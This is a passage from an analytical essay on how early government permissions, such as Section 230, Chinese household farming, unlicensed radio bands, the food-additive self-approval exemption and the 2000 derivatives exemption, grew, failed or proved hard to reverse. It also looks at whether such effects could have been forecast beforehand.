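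The effect can last if the odds of withdrawal fall as people adapt. If the yearly chance of withdrawal starts at 5% and halves every decade, the permission has about a 36% chance of surviving indefinitely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, relies on a similar mechanism. Rulers who can secure their power for ten years may use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill expects advanced AI to make this much easier, for instance by enforcing a constitution indefinitely. He accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux so far, so his argument depends more on future technology than on the historical record.

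Some historical cases fit this pattern and others don't. Engineers replaced the internet's earlier protocol in a day but have spent decades trying to replace IPv4. In China, by contrast, household contracts replaced almost all collective farming within about five years, even though the party and local officials had supported it and people had been used to it for twenty years. A political crisis or a change of leaders can make arrangements that seemed fixed easier to change.

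### First movers in the AI market

*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) applies the political side of this argument to AI. It describes a race between policymakers, who need time to learn which rules are best, and an industry that gains political power as it grows. By the time policymakers know what to do, the industry may be able to stop them. Waiting for more evidence is therefore a permissive choice, and it becomes riskier as the industry grows.

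Companies in the industry also compete politically. Early entrants can lobby for standards that favour their own technology, which gives later entrants a reason to imitate it and compete under the same standards. Other approaches may then go unexplored, regardless of their merits.

The argument depends on several assumptions, which Callander supports with reasoning and examples rather than estimates. It assumes that policymakers can learn about harms only by letting people use the technology. If laboratory tests were enough, regulators could wait before letting the industry expand. It also assumes that market success brings political power. Callander lists four sources of that power: the number of votes linked to the industry, money, votes in the places that decide elections, and public sympathy. Money can clearly matter, since the cryptocurrency industry became the largest political contributor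 in the 2024 American elections. But an AI industry could grow richer and less popular at the same time, and the race Callander describes would then be closer than it looks. The argument also assumes that the industry stays fairly united, but rival firms may want different rules.

Callander proposes two ways to slow the conversion of money into influence. A legislature could give authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry is strong, although the industry may capture the agency. The legislature could also separate the parts of the business with the most money from those with the most jobs and public goodwill.

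### When a permission does not grow

Many permissions have nothing to multiply their effects. Some activities become less attractive as more people take them up. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive once engineers have used the best dam sites. In his model, technologies like this settle into stable market shares, and an early advantage fades. The same can happen when the benefits of practice run out early, because latecomers can then catch up. An exemption for a trade of this kind may help the people who use it without changing much else.

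A head start also counts for less when customers can switch easily or a rival is clearly better. Sony's Betamax video recorders had a lead of about two years over VHS, but their first cassettes held only an hour, too short for a film or a football game, and VHS soon overtook Betamax. Puffert cites research suggesting that increasing returns then helped VHS, as suppliers backed the system they expected to win.

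A permission may lack something it needs, as the access-charge exemption did at first. The people it benefits may be too few or too scattered to defend it, or it may alarm a larger group that does organise. Other places may also copy the general idea but improve the details. In the 1990s, the legal scholars Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein studied American state laws that allowed limited liability companies, which protect their owners from the firm's debts. The laws grew more alike, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard.

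## Similar permissions that stayed small or did harm

Writers remember household farming, Section 230 and the open internet because they grew. Studying only such cases causes selection bias, because it leaves out permissions that began the same way and came to nothing. Suppose the ten most famous permissions all had broad wording and no end date. Those features might help a permission grow, but if most of the forgotten permissions had them too, they would not explain why only some grew. Testing this requires comparing permissions that started out alike and ended differently.

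The FCC, the US agency that exempted data services from access charges, opened two sets of frequencies to unlicensed devices within about eight years of each other. One now carries Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, while the other mostly served cordless phones.

### Two openings in the radio spectrum

The FCC licenses most uses of the airwaves, but since 1938 it has let people run some weak transmitters without a licence. For decades it allowed one narrow use at a time, usually at an industry's request. In 1979 it hired Michael Marcus, an engineer from a Pentagon think tank, to look for rules that held back new technology. Marcus suggested spread spectrum, a military technique that spreads a signal over a much wider band than it needs. This makes the signal harder to jam and less disruptive to other users.

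The FCC commissioned a $55,652 study from the MITRE Corporation. According to the Information Economy Project's *The Genesis of Unlicensed Wireless Policy* (2008), the study found no strong demand from industry and described the technology as complex and therefore costly. But it also raised the idea of using the industrial, scientific and medical (ISM) bands, which few licensed users wanted because microwave ovens and factory heaters already made so much radio noise there.

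On 9 May 1985 the FCC allowed spread-spectrum devices of up to one watt in three ISM bands, for almost any purpose. Most of the industry had objected. According to Marcus's *Early Civil Spread Spectrum History*, even the makers of cordless phones opposed the plan, fearing it would displace their own request for more frequencies. One of the few supporters was Lucasfilm, which had had trouble transmitting the voice of the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO. Within six months the FCC had moved Marcus to an ill-defined job in its enforcement arm.

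Not much happened at first. The first real commercial product appeared in 1988, and *Unlicensed and Unshackled* (Carter, Lahjouji and McNeil, 2003), a paper by FCC staff, counts only 12 device approvals in 1990. By 2002 there were 928 a year. The upward trend is clear, though approvals are only a rough guide because they are for models rather than sales.

The second opening began in 1991, when Apple was developing the Newton, a handheld computer, and asked the FCC for frequencies on which portable computers could exchange data without licences or airtime charges. Henry Goldberg, Apple's lawyer in the proceeding, gives an account of it in *Grazing on the Commons* (2008). Makers of cordless phones and wireless office switchboards joined in, and the FCC eventually set aside 20 megahertz for "unlicensed personal communications", half for data and half for voice.

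About 400 fixed microwave radio links already occupied the band, according to a summary for the standards group IEEE 802.11 (1993). The FCC required these users to move and the makers of the new devices to pay for it, through a body called UTAM that collected a fee on each device. An office switchboard stays where it is installed, so UTAM could check that no microwave link was nearby, but a laptop could be used anywhere, so every link in the country had to move before anyone could sell laptop devices for the band. UTAM therefore needed fees to clear the band, but laptop makers could not sell devices and pay those fees until the band was clear. The phone and switchboard makers controlled UTAM and had little reason to speed up work on the half of the band meant for data. Apple lost interest after it discontinued the Newton, which it had planned to connect over the band.

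Carter and colleagues count 47 approvals for the band between 1996 and 2002, with none in 2002. In 2004 the FCC took back the data half because nobody was using it. It also allowed wider channels in the voice half and let data share the space. Cordless phones then filled it. By 2009 the phone standard that used this band had more than 70% of the American cordless market, according to the FCC's *Amendment of Part 15 of the Commission's Rules Regarding Unlicensed Personal Communications* (2010). This was a much smaller use than Apple had in mind.

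### What differed

A permission without a purpose doesn't necessarily work better than one designed for a product. In a third opening, Apple asked in 1995 for frequencies around 5 gigahertz, again for computer networks, and the FCC granted them in 1997. Nobody had to pay to move existing users to other frequencies, and device approvals climbed quickly.

| Permission | Who pressed for it | Main burden on a new device | Approvals in 2002 |
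|---|---|---|---|
| ISM bands, 1985 | FCC staff | Spread-spectrum signal, power limit | 928 |
| Personal communications, 1993 | Apple, then phone makers | Paying to clear the band, a set protocol | 0 |
| 5 gigahertz, 1997 | Apple | Different rules for each part of the band | 103 |

Benkler (2012), in *Open Wireless vs. Licensed Spectrum*, calls the personal communications band the clearest failure among unlicensed allocations. He blames the band's division into small pieces and the payments for clearing it, which together would probably have been enough to make it fail. Some companies also blamed the FCC's requirement that every device follow a protocol for sharing the band, but Benkler thinks nobody can tell how much harm that did by itself.

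Timing also mattered, because the ISM bands had been available for eight years when the personal communications band opened. Carter and colleagues note that the ISM bands and the 5 gigahertz band took over many of the uses planned for the personal communications band. This weakens the comparison a little. If the FCC had never opened the ISM bands, computer makers would have had more reason to fight over clearing the personal communications band.

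Free access and a general purpose do not guarantee growth either. In 2010 the FCC opened unused television channels, known as white spaces, and said their potential uses were "limited only by the imagination". Five years later about 600 white-space devices were operating in the United States, according to RCR Wireless News' *3.5 GHz and 5G* (2016). A device had to check a database of local stations before transmitting, and the big cities, where most customers live, had few empty channels.

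### Whether Wi-Fi was an accident

In *Where Did Wi-Fi and Bluetooth Come From?* (2010), Marcus does not claim to have foreseen Wi-Fi. He writes that in the early 1980s there was no general agreement that local computer networks would become widespread, let alone wireless ones. This is believable, since people who took part in famous decisions usually exaggerate their own foresight. He adds that European authorities did anticipate the need several years later and developed a standard called HiperLAN by consensus, but it never had much impact.

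Blevins (2023) argues in *The Policy Origins of Wi-Fi* that Wi-Fi resulted from a series of FCC decisions over several decades, not a lucky accident. Blevins gives the most credit to the design of those decisions. The rules were simple and generic, and the FCC resisted pressure from established companies to require particular technologies. The 5 gigahertz band supports this argument. It was split into three pieces, each with its own limits, and it struggled until the FCC simplified the rules in 2014, as The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Triumph of Wi-Fi* explains.

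But later attention from regulators also nearly stopped Wi-Fi. Some early manufacturers cut costs by building devices that barely spread their signals, and their competitors complained. In 1990 the FCC responded with a technical test for direct-sequence devices, one of the two permitted types and the one Wi-Fi later used. When Wi-Fi's designers proposed a faster signal, people inside and outside the agency doubted that it passed the test. According to Marcus, the FCC quietly decided not to pursue the question. Then the backers of a rival system, HomeRF, asked for a rule change so that it could go faster too. The Wi-Fi companies opposed the request, the FCC took more than a year to act, and Wi-Fi established itself in the meantime.

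So the FCC did shape Wi-Fi, though not always on purpose. The best evidence that the permission itself mattered comes from electricity meters rather than Wi-Fi. American utilities mostly connect their smart meters by radio, and Benkler reports that three-quarters of these systems use unlicensed frequencies. European rules left little unlicensed space below 1 gigahertz and imposed tight power limits, and the few wireless systems there relied almost entirely on licensed mobile networks. Benkler favours unlicensed spectrum, and European utilities differ in other ways, but the rules probably help explain why they used so little unlicensed radio.

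### Special economic zones

In 1980 China allowed four coastal cities, Shenzhen, Zhuhai, Shantou and Xiamen, to accept foreign investment on easier terms and at lower tax rates than the rest of the country. Forty years later Shenzhen's economy was about ten times the size of Shantou's. Shenzhen borders Hong Kong, whose manufacturers wanted cheaper land and labour. Shenzhen's zone also covered about 327 square kilometres, while Shantou's started with less than two.

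Shenzhen's success made zones popular. The United Nations trade agency UNCTAD counted nearly 5,400 of them in 147 economies in 2019. *Toward Economically Dynamic Special Economic Zones in Emerging Countries* (Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong, 2019) used satellite images of night lights to measure the growth of 346 zones in 22 countries. Growth was hard to sustain after the early years. Large zones and zones near big markets tended to do better, but generous tax breaks were not a reliable advantage.

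The economist Jin Wang found in *The Economic Impact of Special Economic Zones* (2013) that even within China, later zones produced smaller gains than early ones. Later zones competed with earlier ones for the same investors and offered fewer advantages that firms couldn't get elsewhere. Night-light data may also overstate the gains in zones that did grow, because a new factory looks the same in the data as one that moved from the next town to save tax. Most countries that copied Shenzhen's tax rules had no equivalent of Hong Kong nearby.

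### Food ingredients that companies approve themselves

In 1958 Congress required companies to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before using a new food additive, but it defined "food additive" to exclude substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe. Congress did not want the agency to spend its time on vinegar, salt and baking powder, which people had long eaten.

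But the exemption also covered new substances if scientific studies had shown them to be safe, and the law did not require the FDA to make that judgment. A company could hire experts, conclude that its ingredient qualified and start selling it. In 1997 the FDA proposed a voluntary system in which companies could send it their conclusions for review, and began running it immediately. The Pew Charitable Trusts estimated that companies had cleared about 1,000 ingredients without informing the FDA.

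The exemption largely replaced the rule. The Environmental Working Group, which campaigns for stricter controls, counted 766 new food chemicals between 2000 and 2021, and companies had used the exemption for 756 of them. The FDA did see many of these through its voluntary review. But *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (Neltner et al., 2013) examined 451 voluntary notices and found that none of the safety judgements came from a panel independent of the company. An employee of the manufacturer made the judgement in 22% of the notices, an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer in 13%, and a panel picked by the manufacturer or the consulting firm in 64%.

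It is harder to say how many people the exemption has hurt. Partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, stayed in American food for decades as "generally recognised as safe". When the FDA proposed ending that status in 2013, government scientists estimated that removing the remaining trans fat could prevent up to 7,000 deaths from heart disease a year. But these oils were already common before 1958, when few scientists suspected they were harmful, and regulators might well have approved them if approval had been required.

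Tara flour, a plant protein, is a clearer example of a new ingredient that nobody outside the industry had checked. In 2022 the FDA received 393 reports of illness from people who had eaten a frozen lentil dish containing it, and 133 of them had gone to hospital. Investigators suspected the flour but never proved how it could have caused the illnesses. Two years later the FDA announced that tara flour did not qualify for the exemption. Most self-approved ingredients have probably harmed nobody, but the FDA can't easily tell because it has no complete list of them.

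In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending secret self-approval, and the agency planned a rule requiring companies to notify it of these decisions. Companies would still choose their own experts, and notifying the FDA is not the same as getting its approval, but the agency would at least know what they were adding to food.

### Derivatives between large firms

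A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a company's ability to repay its debts. Some trade on exchanges, while others are private, "over-the-counter" contracts between two firms. In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted most private derivatives between large or sophisticated parties from federal regulation and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied.

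The notional value of outstanding contracts rose sevenfold, from $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. Notional value exaggerates the money at stake. If two firms exchange fixed for variable interest on $100 million, the contract counts as $100 million, even though the payment between them may be only a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Credit default swaps, which pay the buyer if a borrower defaults, grew faster, from $6 trillion in 2004 to $58 trillion in 2007.

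The insurer AIG had sold this kind of protection on $78 billion of securities backed largely by mortgages. No regulator required it to set aside money against losses, and it had set aside very little. When the securities fell in value, its customers demanded collateral that it did not have. The government eventually committed up to $182 billion to keep AIG going. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to find the causes of the crash, concluded in 2011 that the exemption was "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis".

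Four of the commission's ten members dissented. One of them, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy and pointed out that when the bank Lehman Brothers failed, the swaps written on its debt settled for a net payment of only $5.2 billion. The market's growth is also hard to attribute to the exemption. Interest-rate and currency swaps grew from about $3.5 trillion in 1990 to $29 trillion in 1997, according to a survey by the dealers' trade association. That is roughly 36% a year, compared with about 30% a year for the whole market after the Act. Regulators had already exempted many swaps in 1993, and much of the trading took place in London. Interest-rate contracts, which made up most of the total, caused little of the trouble.

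The law professor Lynn Stout disagreed in *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (2011), arguing that before 2000, American courts could refuse to enforce a private bet on prices unless one side was hedging a real risk, and that this uncertainty discouraged pure speculation. The argument applies most directly to credit default swaps, since many buyers did not own the debt they were insuring, and some used the swaps to bet against mortgages several times over.

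The exemption probably made the crisis worse without being its main cause. Banks would have lost heavily on American mortgages even without swaps, and Ireland and Spain had housing crashes of their own. AIG's collapse looks the most avoidable, because a rule making sellers post collateral from the start would have limited how much protection it could sell. But it isn't certain that anyone would have written that rule. In 1998 the head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission asked whether private derivatives needed more regulation, and the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and Congress all moved to stop her.

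### Why some grew and some did harm

These cases are also a biased sample, since a failed radio band gets studied only if somebody once had hopes for it. A fair test would need a list of permissions drawn up before the results were known. Still, the comparison weakens a few explanations. Corporate lobbying did not decide what grew, because Apple asked for one radio band that flopped and another that did well, while hardly any company wanted the 1985 rules. Official enthusiasm did not predict growth either, since officials had high hopes for the white spaces, which stayed small.

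It seems to have mattered more whether people could act on the permission without waiting for anyone else. A Chinese family could plant its plot that spring, and a bank could sign a swap the same afternoon, but the laptop makers had to wait for hundreds of microwave users to move. Other conditions also had to be in place, such as Hong Kong's manufacturers or, for Wi-Fi, cheap chips and a lot of laptops.

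None of that distinguishes the harmful permissions from the beneficial ones. The derivatives exemption was broad, easy to use and well timed, just as the 1985 radio rules were. The difference lies more in which powers the authorities kept. The FCC gave up control over what the devices were for, but it still limited their power, approved each model, and could order anyone whose device caused interference to switch it off. Neighbours also notice at once when a device ruins their television picture. The FDA gave up even the right to be told about a new ingredient, and damage to the heart can take decades to show. Financial regulators could not see how much protection AIG had sold until its customers demanded payment.

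Section 230 falls somewhere between the two. Kenneth Zeran noticed the harm quickly, but the courts left him with no way to make AOL act.

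## Could the leverage have been recognised beforehand?

A councillor in the town with the Saturday market could have tried to forecast three things about opening the square: the direction of the effect (traders would come), its size (two hundred of them would come) and its side effects (their vans would block the buses). She could easily have been right about one and wrong about the others. In the three famous cases, people at the time usually got the direction right. They were worse at predicting the size, and they mostly missed the side effects or left them to others.

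### What Congress expected of Section 230

Hardly anyone paid attention to Section 230 when it passed. Goldman (2026) writes in *Reflections on Section 230's Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary* that internet executives were too worried about going to jail under the same act's indecency rules to celebrate the liability shield. Companies weren't sure what its odd wording meant until the two *Zeran* rulings of March and November 1997. Because so much of the law's effect came from judges, nobody could have worked out its leverage from the text in February 1996.

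Kosseff (2019), a history of Section 230, found little evidence that any interest group opposed it, probably because the industry was still small. By Cox's account, the House adopted it by 420 votes to 4 without a speech against it, which suggests that nobody expected to lose much. Only 26% of House members had an email address that summer.

The debate contained some foresight. Representative Bob Goodlatte told the House that every American household would soon be able to reach the Library of Congress, universities and news sources, and that a company like Prodigy could not possibly edit everything coming in. He was right about the direction of change, but his examples were libraries and publishers, and the law turned out to matter most for ordinary people posting about one another.

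Wyden is the best witness on whether the size of the law's effects was foreseen. He told Kosseff in 2017, "I never thought that its reach would be this dramatic." Three years later, in a statement that Goldman reprints, Wyden and Cox called the increase in user posts "a desired result of the certainty the law provides". Both remarks can be true if the two men hoped for growth without guessing how much. However, they made the second one while defending the law against amendment, when it helped to present the results as intended.

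Their memories are unreliable on other points too. Cox says no company or lobbyist contacted him or Wyden about the bill, but Kosseff says the two men worked on it with technology companies. Goldman thinks AOL played a key role, because the law's peculiar terms, such as "interactive computer service", match AOL's jargon.

The most striking claim of foresight concerns a side effect of the law. Stanger (2024), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told a House committee that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had remarked to Al Gore that "we were giving a gift to the network effect winners", meaning companies whose services become more useful as more people join. Stanger concludes that Congress should have included a sunset clause, so that the law would expire on a set date unless renewed.

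If Lanier said this in 1996, it was the best forecast anyone made about Section 230. But the report is second-hand and gives no date, and Stanger calls Gore the "former" vice president, so the conversation may have happened after he left office. Even a confirmed 1996 remark would show only that one well-informed person saw the danger. Gore must have heard many predictions about the internet, and people are less likely to repeat the ones that turned out wrong.

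### Household farming had already been tried

Chinese officials had much better evidence, because villages had already tried contracting production to households. In 1956 Li Guimao, the party secretary of Yongjia county in Zhejiang, let one collective do this, then extended the system to the whole county. A provincial newspaper praised it in January 1957. By March the authorities had stopped it, and they dismissed Li and expelled one of his colleagues from the party.

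Anhui tried household plots again in 1961, calling them "responsibility fields", after the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive for rapid industrialisation and collective farming. *Three Freedoms and One Guarantee* reports that a survey of 36 counties that year found an average yield increase of 38.9%. Because 1960 was a famine year, yields would have recovered somewhat under any system, and officials who had backed the plots had reason to report good results. Still, the gain was large enough to be worth investigating.

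The national leadership knew about the trial. In *Transmitted by the CCP CC General Office*, dated 3 May 1961, the party's central office circulated Anhui's own report on it. According to the historians Teiwes and Sun, Ke Qingshi, the head of the party's East China bureau, had already replied that Anhui should experiment with the method but not popularise it. That reply makes sense only if Ke thought the method might spread. Mao supported the trial at first but later turned against it, and the party ended the policy in 1962.

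Chinese leaders could also have learned from other countries. A Chinese account translated by the American service JPRS (1989) notes that Yugoslavia had copied the Soviet collective farms, watched its agriculture decline, and disbanded more than 7,000 cooperatives. Its writers strongly favoured the reform and knew how it had turned out, so they may have picked examples that supported it. Tang objected that private farms had brought no notable results in some socialist countries, so foreign experience was mixed.

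By 1980 even opponents of household farming admitted that it raised output. Meng quotes some who called it "wonderful" for production and "hateful" for the direction of the country. Their dispute with Wan Li was mostly about whether more grain justified the political consequences, so better harvest forecasts would not have settled it.

Both opponents and supporters underestimated the effect of household farming. Opponents predicted that output would rise quickly in the first year, slowly in the second and not at all in the third. Growth continued until 1984, but they were right that the gain was largely a one-off. Supporters had modest hopes too. When the leadership approved the 1983 policy document, Bo Yibo, a vice premier, admitted that he had first accepted household farming as a stopgap and that everyone had underestimated its power.

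The opponents were better at predicting side effects. They warned that villages would stop building shared works once each family farmed for itself. Communes had also paid for village medical schemes, which covered about 90% of villages in the 1970s and about 5% by the mid-1980s. But the arguments Meng records were mostly about grain and socialism, and the movement of about 280 million workers away from their villages was arguably a larger consequence than either.

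### Forecasts for the commercial internet

The people who argued over commercial traffic on the internet left the fullest record. *Commercialization of the Internet* (Kahin 1990) summarises a workshop held at Harvard in March 1990 for officials, carriers and academics. Use of the NSFNET backbone was growing by 15–20% a month, enough to multiply traffic five to nine times in a year, and commercial services regularly asked for access. Stephen Wolff of the National Science Foundation suggested barring email and newsgroups from the backbone so that private carriers would take them over. That would have cut traffic by about 30%, but at that rate of growth traffic would have returned to its previous level two months later.

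The government had already committed itself to this direction. Kahin quotes a 1989 White House paper that proposed making the research network the prototype for one that could reach "every home, office and factory". The main worries at the workshop were overload, unfair competition with private data networks, and possible antitrust problems if the dominant backbone became a for-profit business. Kahin also noted that hardly anyone was selling information over the network yet.

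Two years later, in *Testimony of Mitchell Kapor* (1992), Kapor gave a House subcommittee a much bolder forecast. He said that by the end of the next decade, network links would connect nearly all American homes and businesses and become the main channels for commerce, learning and entertainment. About seven in ten American households had internet access at home in 2010, so he was a few years early. That is a very good forecast over 18 years, made when the internet had about three million users.

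Kapor also recognised the leverage. He told the subcommittee that the patterns set by pioneering networks would "play a critical role in shaping the Nation's information infrastructure". But he was speaking partly as chairman of the Commercial Internet Exchange, whose members wanted the business, and companies often tell legislators that their issue will shape the future. Many other people were forecasting home networks for shopping and entertainment. Time Warner built one for interactive television in Orlando, Florida, and closed it in 1997. Anyone who collected such forecasts in 1992 would have found wide agreement that a major change was coming, but very little about which network would carry it.

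By 1997 the internet's growth was plain. In *Digital Tornado*, an FCC staff paper, Werbach (1997) described a feedback loop in which more users pay for more capacity and services, which attract more users. He cited an estimate of up to half a billion users by 2000, and the actual number was about 400 million. He also named two rules that were still shaping the internet's growth, the exemption from access charges, by then 14 years old, and the flat monthly price of local calls. Werbach admitted that few people would have expected a network built for several dozen institutions to reach tens of millions of users. Even Cerf had thought 32-bit addresses would be enough for what he believed was an experiment.

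All three were much weaker on side effects. Kapor worried that the network might divide Americans into information "haves" and have-nots. Werbach discussed the strain on telephone exchanges at length but left out privacy, security and intellectual property, which he said were no less important. Kahin's report mentions security in one sentence, only to say that it does not discuss the subject. That sentence was routine in its series, and a paper about telephone rules has no duty to cover fraud. But because everyone treated such matters as outside their remit, nobody had the job of asking what a network designed for researchers who trusted one another would be like once it was full of strangers.

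### Possible warning signs

Few legislators will have an adviser like Kapor, and if they did, they would have trouble telling him apart from the other witnesses. They might do better to look at the situation the permission would change. The famous cases suggest five things to look for.

A single gatekeeper may be holding back many people, so that one decision releases them all. The Chinese Communist Party did this by banning household farming, as did the National Science Foundation through its rules in 1992, when only one company could sell connections that carried commercial traffic across the backbone to the regional networks. Starting may also cost people little. A family needed only seed and a plot, and people posting messages online had already paid most of the cost when they bought a computer. People may also be able to keep what they gain, as Chinese households did once they had met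 their quota.

People may already be breaking the rule, as when villagers in Xiaogang risked prison to divide their land. Kapor told Congress that people were already using email for business "with impunity", because nobody could read their messages to check. Finally, others may be able to copy the first users easily. Fengyang's neighbours could copy what they saw across the field boundary, and The New York Review of Books reported that a visiting delegation noticed a "learn-from-Anhui" movement. Imitation by other teams also alarmed the county secretary who had first let Xiaogang carry on.

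Here is how the signs would have looked when each permission began:

| Permission | One gatekeeper removed | Cheap to start | Gains kept | People already breaking the rule | Easy to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household farming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial internet traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section 230 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1985 radio bands | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
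| 1993 personal communications band | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Television white spaces | Yes | No | Yes | Not for data | Only where channels were empty |

The first four grew very large and the last two stayed small. Whether people could keep their gains doesn't distinguish them, because they could in every case. Whether the policy removed a gatekeeper is a poor guide too. The FCC removed one when it opened the white spaces, yet their use stayed small. Section 230 had very large effects without removing one, since anybody could already start a message board and the obstacle was the risk of a lawsuit. An observer looking for cheap entry would have dismissed the 1985 radio rules, because the FCC's own study had called the technology complex and costly.

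Rule-breaking appears only in cases that grew, but relying on it as a sign would have missed Section 230 and Wi-Fi. A permission also changes less when more people are already doing what it allows. In 1995 Congress repealed the national speed limit, which millions of Americans broke every day. Many states raised their limits, and drivers went only a little faster.

Of the signs in the table, easy copying best matches the outcomes. All four permissions that grew had it, and the personal communications band lacked it because nobody could sell a laptop device for the band until the microwave users had moved. Six cases are far too few to prove anything, though, and the signs came from household farming and commercial traffic, so they were bound to fit those two cases.

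Some differences in outcome can't be predicted from the permission alone. Shenzhen and Shantou received similar privileges in the same year, so a checklist of this kind would have given them nearly the same score. Their outcomes differed mostly because Shenzhen is next to Hong Kong.

The signs also don't show whether growth would be good. The exemptions for derivatives and food ingredients were cheap to use and easy to copy, and the users kept the gains. A regulator who had noticed this in 2000 would have had good reason to expect a much larger derivatives market, but would still have needed to ask who would pay if the sellers of protection couldn't.

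### How often a sign would be right

Even a good sign gives many false alarms when the base rate is low. Suppose that governments grant 1,000 permissions and 5 of them grow very large. Suppose also that some sign is present in 80% of the 5 and in 10% of the other 995:

| | Grows very large | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 4 | about 100 | about 104 |
| Sign absent | 1 | about 895 | about 896 |

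The sign flags about 104 permissions, 4 of which grow very large. A flagged permission therefore has about a 1 in 26 chance of doing so, nearly eight times the chance of a permission picked at random. This makes the sign useful, but anyone who predicted very large growth for every flagged permission would be wrong 25 times out of 26.

Requiring two signs would help a great deal if they were independent. The second sign would keep about 3 of the 4 real cases and only 10 of the 100 false ones, so roughly one in four of the remaining cases would be real. But the signs tend to go together, since things that are cheap to start are usually easy to copy. If half of the 100 false cases also showed the second sign, about 53 cases would remain, and only 3 would be real.

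These numbers are invented, and the real ones are probably less favourable. American federal agencies issue about 3,000 final rules a year. If one in ten is a permission, they issue 3,000 permissions in a decade. At a rate of 5 in 1,000, 15 of those would have very large consequences, which seems too many for federal agencies alone. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, the same sign would still appear in about 100 of every 1,000 permissions, and on average fewer than one of those 100 would have very large consequences.

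The 10% figure is probably too optimistic as well. A city's decision to let cafés put tables on the pavement could show all five signs: the council was the only gatekeeper, tables are cheap, the café keeps the takings, some owners were already doing it without permission, and the café next door can copy the idea within days. The likely result is just more tables, because the width of the pavement limits their number and one café's tables do little to make the next café's more valuable. Looking for increasing returns as well would remove some false alarms like this, but they are much easier to recognise after something has grown.

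The harm from false alarms depends on what a government does with the list. Reading 104 rules more carefully is modest work if it catches 4 that will reshape an industry. Refusing all 104 would block about 100 ordinary permissions, most of them presumably useful.

### Hindsight and long-range forecasts

In a test of hindsight bias, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. Afterwards they asked the students to recall their estimates. When students thought an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it higher odds than they had.

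Hindsight bias makes Wyden's 2017 admission more believable than the 2020 joint statement, because the admission runs against that bias. It also casts doubt on the table of signs, because anyone filling it in now knows which radio band came to carry Wi-Fi. A fairer test would be to have people score permissions that governments are granting today and check the scores in twenty years. A quicker test would be to have people score old documents with the names and dates removed, though household farming would be hard to disguise.

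Long-range forecasting has had few proper tests because researchers have to wait so long for the answers. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) reports one. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked specialists and generalists for the chances of events such as a country acquiring nuclear weapons or its borders changing, over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so expertise can help over decades on at least some questions. But the questions were about things that change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance. A technology with increasing returns is probably harder to forecast, since small early events can decide the outcome. Experts underestimated solar power for more than a decade, even while its growth was plainly visible.

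Forecasting contests, which AI systems now enter alongside people, give much quicker feedback, but only because most of their questions have answers within months. Forecasters who do well on those questions may not do well on questions about outcomes decades away. A thirty-year forecast of the effects of Section 230, made when it became law in 1996, could not have been scored until 2026.

Forecasting contests also depend on their organisers to write the questions, and foreseeing a side effect is mostly a matter of thinking of it. In 1996 a forecaster could have given sensible odds on whether the liability shield would one day protect software that chooses which posts a teenager sees, but nobody asked. No contest could ever score a question about how things would have turned out without a permission.

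AI systems could still help with the easier task of searching thousands of new rules for warning signs, which no committee has the staff to do. Their skill at this is hard to test because a system that has read the history of the internet will flag the 1985 radio rules from hindsight. Researchers could avoid this problem by training a model only on text from before 1985 and giving it that year's new rules, including the radio rules.

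## How hard early permissions are to withdraw

Governments would need much less foresight if they could easily withdraw the permissions that turned out badly. The age of a law such as Section 230 is weak evidence that they can't. A better test would compare places that narrowly chose to permit something with places that narrowly chose not to, and check whether they still differ decades later.

### Referendums that nearly went the other way

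In *Persistence in Policy* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced what happened to more than 800 American state policies that had gone to close referendums since 1900. A vote counted as close if it fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%.

Suppose 50.6% of voters in one state approve a measure and 49.4% of voters in another approve a similar one. Opinion in the two states is almost identical, and rain in a few counties could have swapped the results, but only the first state gets the policy. Comparing measures that barely passed with measures that barely failed is therefore close to running an experiment that assigns the policy by coin toss. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. The later gap between the two groups estimates the effect of passing a measure, compared with what would have happened if it had failed.

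Many of the narrowly defeated measures passed within a few years or decades, but after that the gap between them and the narrowly approved ones barely shrank. A century after the vote, just under 80% of the narrowly approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrowly defeated ones.

That is a very different pattern from the imaginary legislature with a constant 5% chance each year of withdrawing or granting a permission:

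| Years after the decision | Gap if the yearly odds never change | Gap after close referendums |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 points | over 40 points |
| 40 | 1.5 points | over 40 points |
| 100 | almost nothing | over 40 points |

The odds of reversal must therefore fall steeply as a policy ages. In the research summary *How long do policy changes matter*, Freitas-Groff writes that charity analysts typically count winning a policy change as about five extra years of the policy. A gap of 40 percentage points that lasts a century adds at least 40 years within that century. Freitas-Groff estimates the average at 100 years or more, but that figure requires guessing what happens after the data end. Even the finding that the gap lasts a century rests on the oldest votes, since a 1960 referendum is not yet a century old.

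### Refusals last too

In the referendum data, voters and legislators reversed refusals more often than approvals, but most refusals lasted. A hundred years on, just over 60% of the narrowly defeated policies were still not in force, while just over 20% of the approved policies had disappeared. This gives only limited support to the idea that refusing a permission is the safe choice because a government can always say yes later. The comparison also groups approved bans with approved permissions, so an early prohibition may last as long as an early permission.

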